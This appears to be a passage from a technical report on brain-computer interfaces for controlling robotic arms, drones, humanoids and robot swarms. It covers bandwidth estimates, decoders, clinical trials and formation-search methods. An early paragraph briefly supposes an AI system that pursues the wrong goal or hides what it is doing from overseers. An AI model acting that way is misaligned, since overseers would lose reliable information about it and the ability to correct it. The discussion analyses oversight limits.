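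The argument seems to be that AI systems will think and act much faster than people can talk or type, so people will fall behind and lose the ability to direct them unless a wide enough link lets them keep up. This would work only if people are held back by how fast they can talk or type. Zheng and Meister quote Musk as saying, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow."

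Zheng and Meister think he has misidentified the bottleneck. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. They get the first figure by estimating how many different actions a person could choose between in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at one bit per character gives 10 bits per second.

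A typist's speed might be limited by the fingers rather than the mind. Zheng and Meister's most interesting evidence on this comes from people who study a Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the studying took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in roughly 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second, while hardly needing their fingers. Competitors tend to split their time about equally between studying and solving, whereas we would expect solving to take far longer if movement were the bottleneck.

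Zheng and Meister predict from this that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. They call the feeling of having a much faster mind "the Musk illusion". Because a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, they feel as though they could have them all at once.

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech, though their method of counting one bit per character would put comfortable narration at only 13. A link several times faster than typing is therefore compatible with the evidence, but one a thousand times faster is much harder to reconcile with it.

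One objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said including processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

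Angle calculates that describing a human posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten updates a second. A link that could draw on the brain's unconscious control of movement might therefore carry far more than 10 bits per second to a robotic body, which matters for someone who wants to inhabit one. This possibility gives much less support to Musk's argument about AI, because deciding whether a machine's plan is acceptable takes the kind of deliberate thinking that Sauerbrei agrees is slow.

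Angle's other objection is about experience. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision carries one bit, and a robot could throw the ball for the player, but this would take away most of the fun. Paralysed people, he argues, may want to move a limb rather than tell a machine to move it. This is a good reason to build better implants, though Angle has a financial interest in the argument because his company sells them. He concedes that present implants would already be fast enough to direct a robot avatar through a chat window if completing tasks were all that counted.

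Jiang leaves open the possibility that the brain forms plans faster than existing measurements show, since those measurements all come from people using their natural bodies. A link might also save time by predicting what the user is about to choose, but someone still has to check the prediction. A decoder may detect a word that the user is only considering, or an action they are about to cancel, and neither is an instruction. Detecting more of these states gives the user more to confirm.

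Zheng and Meister imagine machines with cognition at kilobits per second. Even if an implant raised a person from 10 bits per second to 50, the person would still be twenty times slower than a machine running at one kilobit per second, instead of a hundred times slower, and would still have to choose a few things to check. Sending instructions faster also won't make an AI system follow them if it has learned to pursue the wrong goal or hides what it is doing. An overseer is more likely to lack reliable information about the system than ways to say no to it.

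A more promising version of Musk's idea would replace deliberate instructions with continuous feedback. An implant might pick up signs of surprise, discomfort or a noticed mistake as the user watched the AI work. This could give the AI information that the user would never have time to type. The AI would still have to be designed to learn from the feedback, and the system would need a way to tell a passing reaction from a considered judgement. People often flinch at things they would approve of after a moment's thought, or fail to react to things they would forbid if they understood them.

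## Controlling one robotic arm, drone or body

A menu of four commands is enough to send robots to a doorway, but it would be clumsy for bringing a cup to someone's mouth with a robotic arm, because the user has to change the arm's speed and direction from moment to moment. Continuous decoding allows this by estimating many times a second how the user is trying to move and moving the machine to match.

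### From firing rates to movement

The simplest continuous decoder is one line of algebra:

*v* = *Wx* + *b*

Here *x* lists the firing rate at each electrode (the number of electrical spikes per second from nearby neurons). The output *v* lists the estimated velocity for each degree of freedom. *W* is a table of weights that sets how much each electrode counts towards each velocity, and *b* is an offset that brings *v* to zero when the user is at rest.

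Suppose a robotic hand can only slide left or right, and the implant records two neurons. The first fires faster when the user tries to move right, and the second when the user tries to move left, so their weights are 0.5 and −0.5. At rest they fire at 24 and 20 spikes per second. The weighted sum is 2, so *b* has to be −2 to keep the hand still. When the user tries to move right, the neurons fire at 30 and 16 spikes per second, and the decoder gives 15 − 8 − 2 = 5 centimetres per second. Over the next 50 milliseconds the hand moves 2.5 millimetres to the right, and the computer repeats the calculation with new firing rates.

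With 192 electrodes and four degrees of freedom, *W* has 768 weights. Researchers find them by asking the user to try to copy movements shown on a screen, then choosing the weights whose output is closest to those movements.

Even good weights leave errors in velocity, which add up over time. A steady error of one centimetre per second would carry the hand ten centimetres off course in ten seconds. The user prevents this by watching the hand and trying to move it back when it drifts. So the decoder can be fairly inaccurate at any one instant, as long as the user sees and corrects the errors quickly.

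These corrections can also improve the decoder. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a participant moved virtual fingers to targets on a screen. The researchers assumed that any movement away from a target was a decoder mistake, reversed its direction in the data and retrained the decoder on the corrected data. They could do this because they knew each finger's target.

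### Flying a drone with three groups of fingers

The participant, known as T5, was a 69-year-old man whose spinal cord injury had left him with only small twitches in his arms and legs. He had had 192 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex for more than six years. His virtual thumb could move in two directions. The index and middle fingers moved together, as did the ring and little fingers, giving the hand four degrees of freedom.

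The decoder was a small neural network, which can capture relationships that a single table of weights can't. Its input was the strength of the spiking signal at each electrode over the last 150 milliseconds. Willsey and colleagues removed the offset (the equivalent of *b* above) from the final layer to make it harder for the network to learn a constant drift.

With two degrees of freedom, T5 took an average of 1.33 seconds to move the fingers to their targets. With four he took 1.98 seconds, and he completed about 98% of the trials either way. Settling the fingers after they first reached the targets took up more than half of the extra time, so keeping several fingers in place seems to have been harder than moving them. With practice he cut that to 1.58 seconds per target, or 76 targets a minute. This came to 2.6 bits per second, well below the best cursor rates, so controlling more degrees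 of freedom doesn't automatically let a user convey more information.

T5 then used the fingers to fly a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, in a simulator. His thumb moved it forwards, backwards and sideways, his index and middle fingers moved it up and down, and his other two fingers turned it. The position of each finger set the drone's speed, so a finger left slightly bent would keep it moving. Errors therefore added up first in the finger's position and then in the drone's. To reduce these errors, the software nudged any finger close to its neutral position the rest of the way back.

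The participant, who can't use his hands, completed an obstacle course 12 times in one day, averaging 222 seconds per run and missing two of 168 rings. He also flew through 28 randomly placed rings in ten minutes. Hitting a ring or straying from the course carried no penalty, so a real drone might have crashed on the same flights.

Willsey and colleagues report more than six times the performance of an earlier EEG-controlled quadcopter, whose users passed 3.1 rings in four minutes. Some of that difference must come from the courses, so the comparison overstates the implant's advantage. On the earlier course, even able-bodied people using a keyboard passed only 12 rings in four minutes, about half T5's best rate on his own course.

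T5 had wanted to fly a drone since before he joined the trial, and he kept asking for more "stick time". He complained that his other fingers sometimes followed his little finger, so the drone went down and left instead of just left. He compared flying to cycling to work while thinking about the day ahead. The comparison suggests an experienced user might have attention to spare for a second machine, though nobody tested him with one.

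Two other results are encouraging for controlling more complicated machines. Adding movements to the decoder did little harm to the ones it already had. When T5 used the four-degree decoder to control only two degrees of freedom, he took 1.21 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for a decoder trained on just those two. The signal-to-noise ratio also kept rising with the number of electrodes, though with diminishing returns. If the measured trend held, ten times as many electrodes would raise it by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7.

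The decoder's stability was much worse. On two days, Willsey and colleagues left a decoder unchanged to see how long T5 could keep using it. He could complete the trials reliably for 20 minutes on the first day and 53 minutes on the second. Retraining the decoder restored his performance, but a user who depended on a robot would not want to stop every hour to do this.

### Moving a robotic hand without surgery

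Distinguishing the fingers of one hand is much harder with scalp recordings, because the areas of the cortex that control them are small and overlap. Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control at individual finger level*, tried to do this with 21 able-bodied people who had used BCIs before. Participants imagined moving one finger, and a robotic hand moved whichever finger the decoder detected.

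After a session of training with the robotic hand, the decoder identified the right finger in 80.56% of trials when the choice was between the thumb and little finger. Adding the index finger as a third option reduced this to 60.61%. Both results were well above the 50% and 33% expected from guessing. But by the formula for bits per selection, the third option reduced the information users could convey with each selection from about 0.29 bits to 0.22.

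Ding and colleagues also scored each trial by majority vote, so a trial could count as correct even if the hand moved the wrong finger for part of it. Such errors would be a problem when holding an object such as a glass.

T5's decoder estimated how fast every finger should move, whereas the EEG decoder chose a finger from a list. Both results could be called finger control, but only T5 could bend one finger halfway while moving another. *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control in BCI-Naïve Stroke Survivors* describes a later experiment in which nine stroke survivors, six of them with impaired movement on one side, did the EEG task. These participants are closer to the people who might need a robotic hand.

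### Robotic arms in clinical trials

People have been controlling machines through implants for about twenty years. According to the review *Brain-computer interface*, a person first received NeuroPort, a 96-electrode implant, in 2004. This was part of a pilot trial called BrainGate, in which four people with paralysis tested control of devices such as a cursor and a robotic orthosis (a powered brace).

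Later participants used robotic arms to reach and grasp, usually with all the fingers moving together. In 2014, Wodlinger and colleagues reported ten-dimensional control of an arm. Willsey and colleagues explain that the arm's user shaped the hand by blending four grasping postures. These postures account for four of the ten dimensions, and the other six are the number needed to place a hand anywhere in space and turn it to any angle.

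More recent work has tried to make the arms usable for longer. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a man who could not move or speak after a stroke used a robotic arm to grasp, move and drop objects by imagining the movements. UCSF (2025) reports that the system worked for seven months without adjustment, whereas earlier devices had lasted a day or two. The system's AI model accounts for the small changes in brain activity that occur as someone repeats an imagined movement. T5's decoder lasted less than an hour, but he was controlling four degrees of freedom at speed, so the two results are hard to compare. A decoder may be easier to keep stable when the task is slower and simpler.

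Neuralink's results with robotic arms are company reports, and the published accounts are mostly short videos and interviews. The fullest account is about Alex Conley, a former mechanic and the first person to use the arm. Barrow Neurological Institute says he can turn on a light switch, open a door or move an object in front of him. He thinks about moving his own arm left or right, and the robot calculates how each joint must turn to take the hand where he wants it, a process called inverse kinematics. He first practised on a screen for days. After the engineers spent one night retraining the models and changing the robot's software, he said it worked "10 times better".

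Rocky Stoutenburgh, who became paralysed in 2006, guided a robotic arm to his face and kissed it, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Neuralink brain chip now helps users control robotic limbs*. HealthExec's *Neuralink users reveal power to move robotic arms, play video games* describes another participant, Nick Wray, picking up a cup. The videos show that these tasks are possible, but not how long the users took to learn them or how often Wray dropped the cup. ClinicalTrialsFind's *CONVOY*, a copy of the arm trial's registry entry from June 2025, lists three participants and a completion date in May 2031.

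In July 2026 the company showed participants using the implant to drive powered wheelchairs along corridors and outdoor paths. They moved a cursor over live video from a camera on the chair, and moving it up drove the chair forwards, according to El Español's *Elon Musk logra un gran hito* (2026). A wheelchair suits this implant well because steering it requires only the two dimensions of a cursor.

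El Periódico's *Primera partida de ajedrez moviendo piezas solo con el pensamiento* (2026) reports that Noland Arbaugh moved physical chess pieces at a robotics conference in Boston, but does not describe the machine that moved them. He may have controlled a robot continuously by steering a gripper to each piece, or he may have only picked a square and let the machine move the piece, which would be much the same as the chess he already played on his laptop.

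A game shown in November 2026 is closer to T5's drone. According to The News International's *Elon Musk shows Neuralink patient playing GTA 6 using only their thoughts*, a participant threw punches in the game by imagining tapping his ring fingers, and raised a plane's nose by imagining sliding his right hand forwards. He used foot movements for extra buttons. This is a sensible way to get more controls from one implant, though Neuralink gave no scores.

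### Adding a sense of touch

Users of most of these arms have only sight to tell them what the hand is doing. As the fingers close around a cup, they hide the points of contact, and watching them shows very little about how hard they are squeezing.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can supply some of this information. Surgeons place electrodes in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Sensors in the robot's fingertips measure pressure, and a computer converts the readings into small pulses of current. The pulses make neurons near the electrodes fire, so the user feels a touch on the part of their own hand that those neurons normally serve. The computer can make the pulses stronger or more frequent as the pressure increases. The user can tell when the robot's fingers have made contact without waiting to see whether the cup moves.

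In 2021 Flesher and colleagues reported in *Science* that touch sensations produced this way improved control of a robotic arm. Touch should help more in the last moments of a grasp, when vision is least useful, than during the reach, which the user can see.

The sensations don't have to feel entirely natural to be useful, but researchers are trying to make them more so. In 2023, Keith Thomas, a man with paralysis, received five electrode arrays, two in the motor cortex and three in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, according to National Geographic. Researchers recorded his brain activity while he imagined someone touching him, then used stimulation to recreate it, according to Smithsonian Magazine. This was part of an effort to restore feeling and movement in his own hands, so it doesn't show what the method would do for a robotic arm. Feedback also added to the surgery, since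 three of the five arrays were for touch.

### Can someone add a third arm?

An able-bodied operator would want to keep using their own hands while controlling a robot. T5 and Conley could not test doing both at once. Penaloza and Nishio tested it in 2018 with a robotic arm that worked alongside the user's natural arms.

The review *Neuro-motor controlled wearable augmentations* and a related paper from the same year describe the method. Participants wore an EEG headset and imagined the third arm's action while doing another task. The researchers used a calibration session to find the frequency band and electrodes that worked best for each person. A simple threshold on signal strength then separated "grasp" from "release". The researchers also tried adding a camera to identify the object and choose a suitable grip.

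Average accuracy during multitasking was 70%. If the choice is between two equally likely actions, each selection conveys about 0.12 bits of information. A third hand that does the wrong thing three times in ten could easily be worse than none, especially when holding something hot. Still, participants wearing a scalp headset performed above chance while doing another task, which is the harder part of the idea.

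The 70% covers only the third arm. If participants were slower or made more mistakes in their other task, they had split their attention among three arms instead of gaining the use of an extra one. A convincing test would measure the natural arms' performance with and without the robotic arm, and give people enough time to practise. In 2021, *Human performance in three-hands tasks* noted that engineers had put far more effort into building extra limbs than into finding out whether people can use three arms reliably.

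### What a humanoid body adds

A humanoid has many more joints than an arm. Designs differ, but one might have seven degrees of freedom in each arm (three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist) and six in each leg (three at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle). With one at the waist and two at the neck, that makes 29 before counting the hands. Two hands as simple as T5's virtual one would bring the total to 37. Hands with four degrees of freedom in every finger and thumb, roughly as people have, would bring it to 69.

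T5 controlled four degrees of freedom, and the 2014 arm experiment reached ten. Inverse kinematics reduces the number the user must control, because the user can specify where each hand should go and leave the joints to the robot. But placing and turning two hands still takes 12, opening and closing them takes two more, and walking takes at least three, to move forwards, move sideways and turn, which makes at least 17 in total. The user would probably have to do one thing at a time, walking to the table first and then reaching for the cup.

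A two-legged robot can tip over, unlike an arm bolted to a table or wheelchair, which stays up even when its user stops concentrating. The robot has no motor that turns its body upright, so it has to push against the floor with its feet or take a step. If its weight is centred a metre above the floor, an uncorrected lean of a fifth of a degree grows to about 14 degrees in 1.58 seconds, the time T5 took to bring his fingers to a target.

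The brain keeps a person balanced mostly without deliberate thought, using signals from the inner ear, muscles and feet. Someone controlling a robot in another room gets no such signals from the robot's body, and would have to see on a video feed that it was leaning. The robot can measure its tilt and respond within milliseconds, so its own software has to keep it standing.

When grasping an object, it is safer for the robot to close its fingers until its sensors detect a firm grip, then hold on until the user tells it to let go. A slipping cup falls about five centimetres in a tenth of a second, before the user can react to the sight of it. The decoder's output is also never quite steady, which makes it difficult to keep hold of an object. T5's fingers needed help from the software just to stay in their neutral position, and a hand that jittered as much would soon drop something.

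In some demonstrations, the user already chooses only the action, and the robot controls its own movements. A Chinese patient with an implant directed a robot dog to fetch a food delivery, according to The Express Tribune's *Tetraplegia patient controls wheelchair,robotic dog using only thoughts in China trial* (2025). He presumably didn't control its four legs individually. CDR.cz's *Stačí si představit pohyb. Nová technologie převádí myšlenky na povely robotovi* describes a similar platform from BrainCo that uses EEG. It learns to recognise the brain pattern for an action such as grasping, and the robot then carries out the whole action. Each new action takes extensive training, so the user would have only a few to choose from.

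The Keck School of Medicine of USC describes an experiment that may be the closest thing to walking a robotic body through implanted electrodes. A woman with epilepsy, who already needed electrodes in her brain for medical reasons, sat on a hospital bed and mimed taking a step. Her brain signals started a robotic exoskeleton across the room, which walked the researcher wearing it around the intensive care unit. This still differs from controlling a robotic body on its own, because the researcher could presumably keep his own balance.

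No one appears to have published a test in which a person controlled a full humanoid robot through an implant. People have steered a humanoid through a maze using EEG, and people with implants have controlled robotic arms, wheelchairs and a robot dog. Controlling a humanoid through an implant may soon be possible if the user only tells it where to walk and what to pick up. Controlling its body as if it were one's own would require decoding many more degrees of freedom than anyone has so far, along with a sense of touch and balance that no implant has supplied.

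## Commanding a group of robots as one unit

Ten wheeled robots on a floor may be much easier to control than one humanoid, even though they have more degrees of freedom. The ten robots have 20, counting only their positions, while walking a humanoid around and using its hands takes about 17. None of the wheeled robots depends on the others to stay upright, and for many jobs it doesn't matter which robot stands where. The operator only has to set a few properties of the whole group, and local rules move each robot.

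Operators can already command a group of robots as one unit with a joystick. Karavas's 2017 Arizona State University thesis, *Brain Computer Interfaces for the Control of Robotic Swarms*, describes a 2009 system in which the operator steers an imaginary ellipse that encloses the swarm. However many robots are inside, the operator uses one joystick to set five values: the lengths of the ellipse's two axes, its two position coordinates on the ground and the direction it faces.

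In the brain-controlled robot groups that Suresh and Schwager, Karavas and colleagues, and Canal and colleagues tested, the user's brain signal conveys only one choice between two options at a time. The systems differ mainly in what that choice controls.

### Gathering and spreading

With Suresh and Schwager's wheeled robots, the user's thoughts choose between gathering and spreading, and eye movements set the direction of travel. Robot *j* pushes or pulls robot *i* according to this law:

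*f*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) = *a*(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*)/*g*² − *b*(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*)/*g*³

Here *g* is the gap between the two robots' edges. The first term pulls robot *i* towards robot *j*, and the second pushes it away. Both contain the same distance, *xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, so the term with the larger fraction, *a*/*g*² or *b*/*g*³, is stronger. Halving the gap multiplies the pull fraction by four and the push fraction by eight, so the push is stronger when the robots are close together and the pull is stronger when they are far apart. They balance when *a*/*g*² = *b*/*g*³, which gives *g* = *b*/*a*.

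For the real robots, "gather" sets *a* to 4 and *b* to 80, so two robots settle at a gap of 20 in the paper's units. "Spread" sets *a* to 2 and leaves *b* at 80, which doubles the gap to 40. If the robots are 40 apart when the user switches to "gather", the pull fraction becomes 4/40², or 0.0025. This is larger than the push fraction of 80/40³, or 0.00125, so the robots move together. At a gap of 20, both fractions equal 0.01 and the robots stop.

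Three robots can all settle at this gap by forming a triangle with equal sides. Four or more robots on a flat floor can't all be the same distance apart. In a large group, the pull of distant robots squeezes neighbours closer together than *b*/*a*, so the designer has to adjust the strengths to the size of the group. For a simulation with 128 robots, Suresh and Schwager made *b* proportional to the number of robots. (Their formula gives "gather" the larger *b*, which by their own law would spread the robots out. They may have numbered the two states the wrong way round.)

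The law also offers some protection against decoding errors. The push between robots grows without limit as they get closer, so in principle a wrong command can change their spacing but can't make them hit each other, though the law doesn't stop them from hitting walls.

Suresh and Schwager tested the system on a course with four legs. In the simulation, the 128 robots travelled around a building on Boston University's campus, and the user had to gather them on the third leg to fit through a narrow passage. The three real robots followed a similar course in the laboratory while the user watched a video feed. The user got both groups around, but the course as described could be completed with only two changes of state, from "spread" to "gather" before the third leg and back afterwards. Suresh and Schwager give no accuracy figure, but their graphs show the decoder mostly in the intended state,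 and they mention a few misread eye movements.

The user spread the robots by relaxing and gathered them by calculating the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Suresh and Schwager chose these thoughts because they were distinct and repeatable, and a minute of training was enough to tell them apart.

If the decoder has learned to distinguish mental effort from rest, other kinds of effort, such as steering, might also gather the robots. Suresh and Schwager didn't test this inference, and the evidence from their results is mixed. The decoder mostly stayed on "spread" for three legs while the user was steering and watching the robots, so ordinary concentration doesn't seem to have been enough to trigger "gather". But in the simulation, the leg where the user had to gather the robots was also the narrow one, where steering was presumably hardest, so some of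 the "gather" signal may have come from the difficulty of the passage. In a better test, the user would do arithmetic on an easy leg and stay relaxed on a hard one.

The user also had to do sums to keep the swarm together while steering with their eyes and watching the robots, which Suresh and Schwager call "quite a mental challenge". Doing the sums leaves the user less attention for deciding where the swarm should go.

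### Setting the distance between drones

In the hybrid system that Karavas describes, the user steers a group of drones with a joystick in the right hand, and an EEG signal sets only how far apart they fly. He developed it in Panagiotis Artemiadis's laboratory, with funding from DARPA and the US Air Force, according to the University of Delaware.

To bring the drones closer together, the user imagines clenching the left hand. To spread them out, the user focuses on their breathing or the tip of their nose. The decoder also has a third category for moving the joystick with the right hand, because this movement changes the EEG too and a decoder with only two categories could mistake it for a spacing command. When the decoder detects joystick movement, the software keeps the spacing fixed.

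The computer then works out a new position for each drone:

new position of drone *i* = *xᵢ* + *u* ± *w*(*c* − *xᵢ*)

Here *u* is the movement from the joystick, *c* is the centre of the group, and *w* sets the size of each change in spacing. The last term applies only when the spacing changes. Its sign is plus to bring the drones together and minus to spread them out. If three drones fly in a line, the middle one stays at the centre while the outer two move inwards or outwards by equal amounts. As in the three-robot system, a central computer does this calculation using positions from tracking cameras.

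Five men aged 22 to 27 first tried the system on a screen. Each had to shrink a disk by imagining the fist, move it into a target circle with the joystick, then expand it to fill the circle. They made 80 attempts, with 60 seconds for each. The system's average accuracy was above 60% and rose with practice. The share of attempts they completed also rose, reaching 100% in some sets of ten attempts.

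People could complete the task so often at this accuracy because later changes to the disk could correct earlier ones. If all changes are the same size and six in ten are right, the user still ends up two steps ahead. But the accuracy figure counts any change that helped to complete the task, including correctly recognised joystick movements, so it is a poor measure of how well people controlled the spacing by thought. Karavas also made the task easier by preventing the disk from leaving the circle once it was inside.

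One participant then flew three real drones through a rectangular hoop. He brought them closer together with the EEG signal, moved them through with the joystick and spread them out again. He had to do this only once. *Systems and methods for a hybrid brain interface for robotic swarms*, an Arizona State University patent covering the same experiment, adds that he was the most accurate of the five participants. The flight shows that the arrangement can work, but one success by the best participant is weak evidence of how often it would work for others.

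Several features of the software made success more likely. It smoothed the signal so that each new reading contributed only about 6% to the running value. It counted a reading towards a change only if the signal's strength agreed with the decoder's choice of category, and it moved the drones only after enough of these readings had added up to a whole step. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable signal, but it slows the response. It therefore suits spacing, which the user can set before reaching the hoop, much better than steering.

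Imagining a clenched fist is an indirect way to command a tighter formation. Artemiadis's laboratory also looked for brain activity that relates to the swarm itself. The University of Delaware reports that swarm cohesion "seems to be represented in the brain" of human supervisors. Karavas, who ran the experiment, is more cautious. He recorded the brain activity of two people watching on-screen robots change how closely they moved in parallel. His brain maps used a 30% threshold for statistical significance, compared with 5% elsewhere in the thesis. At 30%, chance alone would produce many apparent differences. Even a reliable response to watching a swarm change wouldn't show that people could produce the same activity at will to command one.

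In *Towards Brain-Computer Interfaces for Drone Swarm Control* (2020), Jeong, Lee and colleagues tried visual imagery, in which people form a mental picture instead of imagining a movement. They recorded EEG for four scenarios in a drone-swarm simulator and concluded that high-level control was feasible. Users who could picture the result they wanted would have less to memorise, but the decoder would still have to match the picture to one of the commands it had learned.

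### Finding one formation among sixty

A user can control a single property, such as spacing, by increasing or decreasing it. To set a group's position, shape and size this way, the user would have to adjust each in turn. Canal and colleagues instead have the user search for a complete formation through a series of choices between two options.

Their ten robots can form a triangle, square or pentagon in two sizes, centred in any of five columns and two rows, which gives 60 formations (5 × 2 × 3 × 2). The system orders these like words in a dictionary, comparing one feature at a time and moving to the next only if there is a tie. It compares column first (left before right), then row (lower before upper), number of sides (fewer before more) and size (small before large). Every formation in the left-hand column therefore comes before any in the next column, whatever its shape.

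The robots form a shape near the middle of the dictionary. If the formation the user wants comes earlier, the user imagines moving the left hand, and if it comes later, the right. The robots then form a new shape, and the process repeats. Suppose the user wants a large square in the second column and lower row, which is the 16th formation. If the decoder reads every input correctly, the search would probably begin like this:

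| Robots' formation | Place in dictionary | How the wanted formation differs | User imagines moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small triangle, third column, upper row | 31st | Further left | Left hand |
| Large triangle, second column, upper row | 20th | Lower | Left hand |
| Small triangle, second column, lower row | 13th | More sides | Right hand |

The user only has to find the first property that differs and compare it. One input can change several properties at once, as the first input does here.

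If the decoder never made mistakes, the system could discard half of the remaining formations after each input and finish in about six inputs. But one mistake would discard the formation the user wanted. In the experiment, 21.8% of inputs were wrong, and at that rate the chance of getting six right in a row is about 23%.

Canal and colleagues avoid this by giving every formation a probability and never ruling one out completely. All 60 start at 1/60, or 1.67%. If the decoder is wrong with probability *p*, the system updates them after each input as follows:

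- for formations on the side the decoder reports, new probability = old probability × (1 − *p*)/*K*
- for all the others, new probability = old probability × *p*/*K*

*K* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the first input is "left", so the probability of each of the first 30 formations rises to 2.61% and that of each of the other 30 falls to 0.73%. The robots next form the shape that divides the total probability as nearly as possible in half. The second guess is therefore the 20th formation rather than the 15th or 16th, which would halve the first 30, because the other 30 keep some probability in case the first input was wrong. If it was, later inputs can raise the probability of the right formation again.

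The search stops when one formation's probability passes a set threshold, or after 50 inputs. This method is called posterior matching because statisticians call the updated probabilities the posterior distribution. With each input, the user answers a question that is close to fifty-fifty given the earlier inputs, so the input conveys as much information as the error rate allows. Moving through the dictionary one place at a time would take about 15 inputs on average, even without errors, and that number would double each time the dictionary doubled in size.

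The robots work out for themselves how to form each shape. The system assigns high importance to the floor along the shape's outline. Each robot moves towards the importance-weighted centre of the area that is closer to it than to any other robot. The robots therefore gather on the outline and spread out along it. Each needs information only about its neighbours, and no one has to decide which robot goes to which corner. If one robot broke down, the other nine could rearrange themselves to cover the shape without a new command from the user.

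### What people could do with it

The method depends on people being able to use the dictionary, so Canal and colleagues first tested this without brain recording. They recruited 150 people online, showed them pairs of shapes and asked which came first. The median score was 99.3% and the mean was 95.8%. People did as well when the pair differed only in size, the last property in the order, as when it differed in column. A few scored below 50% on rows, probably because they had learned that rule backwards.

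This is good evidence that people can learn the ordering quickly. However, the participants had a reference card, looked at outlines instead of moving robots, and answered with a mouse. An operator would have to make the same comparisons while keeping up motor imagery and watching the robots.

Only one person tested the whole system with brain signals, and he was the paper's first author. He made 70 attempts with ten simulated robots, and the system got 21.8% of his inputs wrong. The robots reached exactly the right formation in 53 attempts (75.7%), compared with 1.67% expected from guessing. He also succeeded in two demonstrations with real robots.

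The 70 attempts came from seven days of testing. On an eighth day, he stopped after three attempts because he felt he had completely lost the ability to control the robots, and 53% of his inputs were wrong. Canal and colleagues excluded that day because they wanted to test the method with a working decoder. That is reasonable for evaluating the search, but someone who relied on the system would still have bad days. Counting the three attempts as failures would lower the success rate only to 73%, but the larger problem is that the system was unusable on one of the eight days.

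His inputs also became less accurate during each attempt, until their accuracy was close to chance. Fatigue may explain this, and the EEG had drifted away from the patterns the decoder learned during training. Long searches relied on his least accurate inputs, so they were less likely to succeed than short ones. Canal and colleagues suggest pausing to recalibrate the decoder, perhaps after 25 inputs.

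### How long a formation takes

Choosing one of 60 formations takes log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. If 21.8% of inputs are wrong, the formula for bits per selection given earlier, with two options, puts the most that each input can carry at:

1 + 0.218 log₂ 0.218 + 0.782 log₂ 0.782 = 0.24 bits

An almost error-free choice would take about 24 inputs (5.9 divided by 0.24). Canal and colleagues estimate that an EEG user can give about 25 inputs before getting tired, so choosing one formation reliably would use nearly all of them.

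Most of the actual searches were shorter than the calculated length, and 49 of the 70 ended within 18 inputs. This is consistent with the calculation because the user accepted the wrong formation about a quarter of the time. By the same formula, choosing among 60 options with 75.7% accuracy conveys about 3.7 bits, which would take about 15 inputs. The early inputs were also more accurate than average, so they carried more information. Some searches ran to the limit of 50 inputs.

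Each input took at least ten seconds, with about five seconds of warning beeps and then five of motor imagery. At that pace, 24 inputs take four minutes, plus the time the robots spend moving after each one. If the robots took five seconds to settle each time, the total would be six minutes. Even excluding the time the robots spend moving, the user conveys only about 0.025 bits per second, roughly a hundredth of the rate T5 reached when moving virtual fingers with his implant.

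This is far too slow for a drone pilot, but it might be acceptable for rearranging a group of robots and then leaving them in place. Better decoding would help a great deal. If 10% of inputs were wrong, each could carry 0.53 bits, and the same choice would take about 11 inputs. Choosing from a dictionary of 729 formations, which Canal and colleagues treat as equivalent to six degrees of freedom, would take about 18. They report good results in simulation at this error rate. When they used the rising error rate from the real experiment, larger dictionaries performed worse because the extra inputs came when the user was least accurate.

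Karavas describes research on a strategy called neglect benevolence, in which the operator waits for a swarm to settle before giving another command. Canal and colleagues build this wait into every input, so the robots have to move into each wrong formation before they reach the right one. A better decoder wouldn't make the robots move any faster. In a room with people or furniture, the extra moves would waste battery power and create more chances for a collision. The user could search for the right formation just as well with a drawing of the robots on a screen, and the real robots could then move once, after the user had found it.

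An able-bodied operator has much quicker ways to control a group. *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026) presents an interface that turns upper-body movements into five continuous commands for a group of drones, after calibration for each user. It still needs testing with physical drones, but it is meant to let the operator use all five commands at once, while the EEG systems offer a single two-way choice. The EEG systems would therefore be most useful to someone who can't use a joystick or move their upper body. Such a person would need another way to steer to use Karavas's hybrid. Canal and colleagues' system needs no steering by hand or eye, though its user still has to see the robots.

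### What group commands leave out

A group command treats the robots as interchangeable, so none of these three systems would let the user give them different jobs or easily deal with a problem that affects only one robot. If one of Suresh and Schwager's robots gets caught on a door frame, the user can move the whole group back or change its spacing, but can't tell that robot alone to reverse. The attraction between robots might make things worse, since the others would keep pulling it towards them with the frame in the way.

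A larger dictionary could include some divided formations, such as half the robots at the door and half in the corridor. Adding a divided version of every existing formation would double the number of entries, but this would add only one bit, or about four more inputs at the error rate Canal and colleagues measured. However, the designer would have to think of each arrangement in advance, and the robots would still divide the positions among themselves. If only one robot had a gripper, the user could not make sure that it went to the door.

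## Directing several robots individually

An operator has to control robots one at a time to give them different jobs or to free one that is stuck. If one of three robots gets caught on a door frame, the operator has to notice that it has stopped, then select it so that the next command doesn't also go to the other two. The operator then tells it to reverse, watches until it comes free, and looks for the next robot that needs help.

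Researchers have mostly used brain signals to select a robot or choose its command. The operator still has to notice problems and check the results by eye.

### Selecting a robot by looking at it

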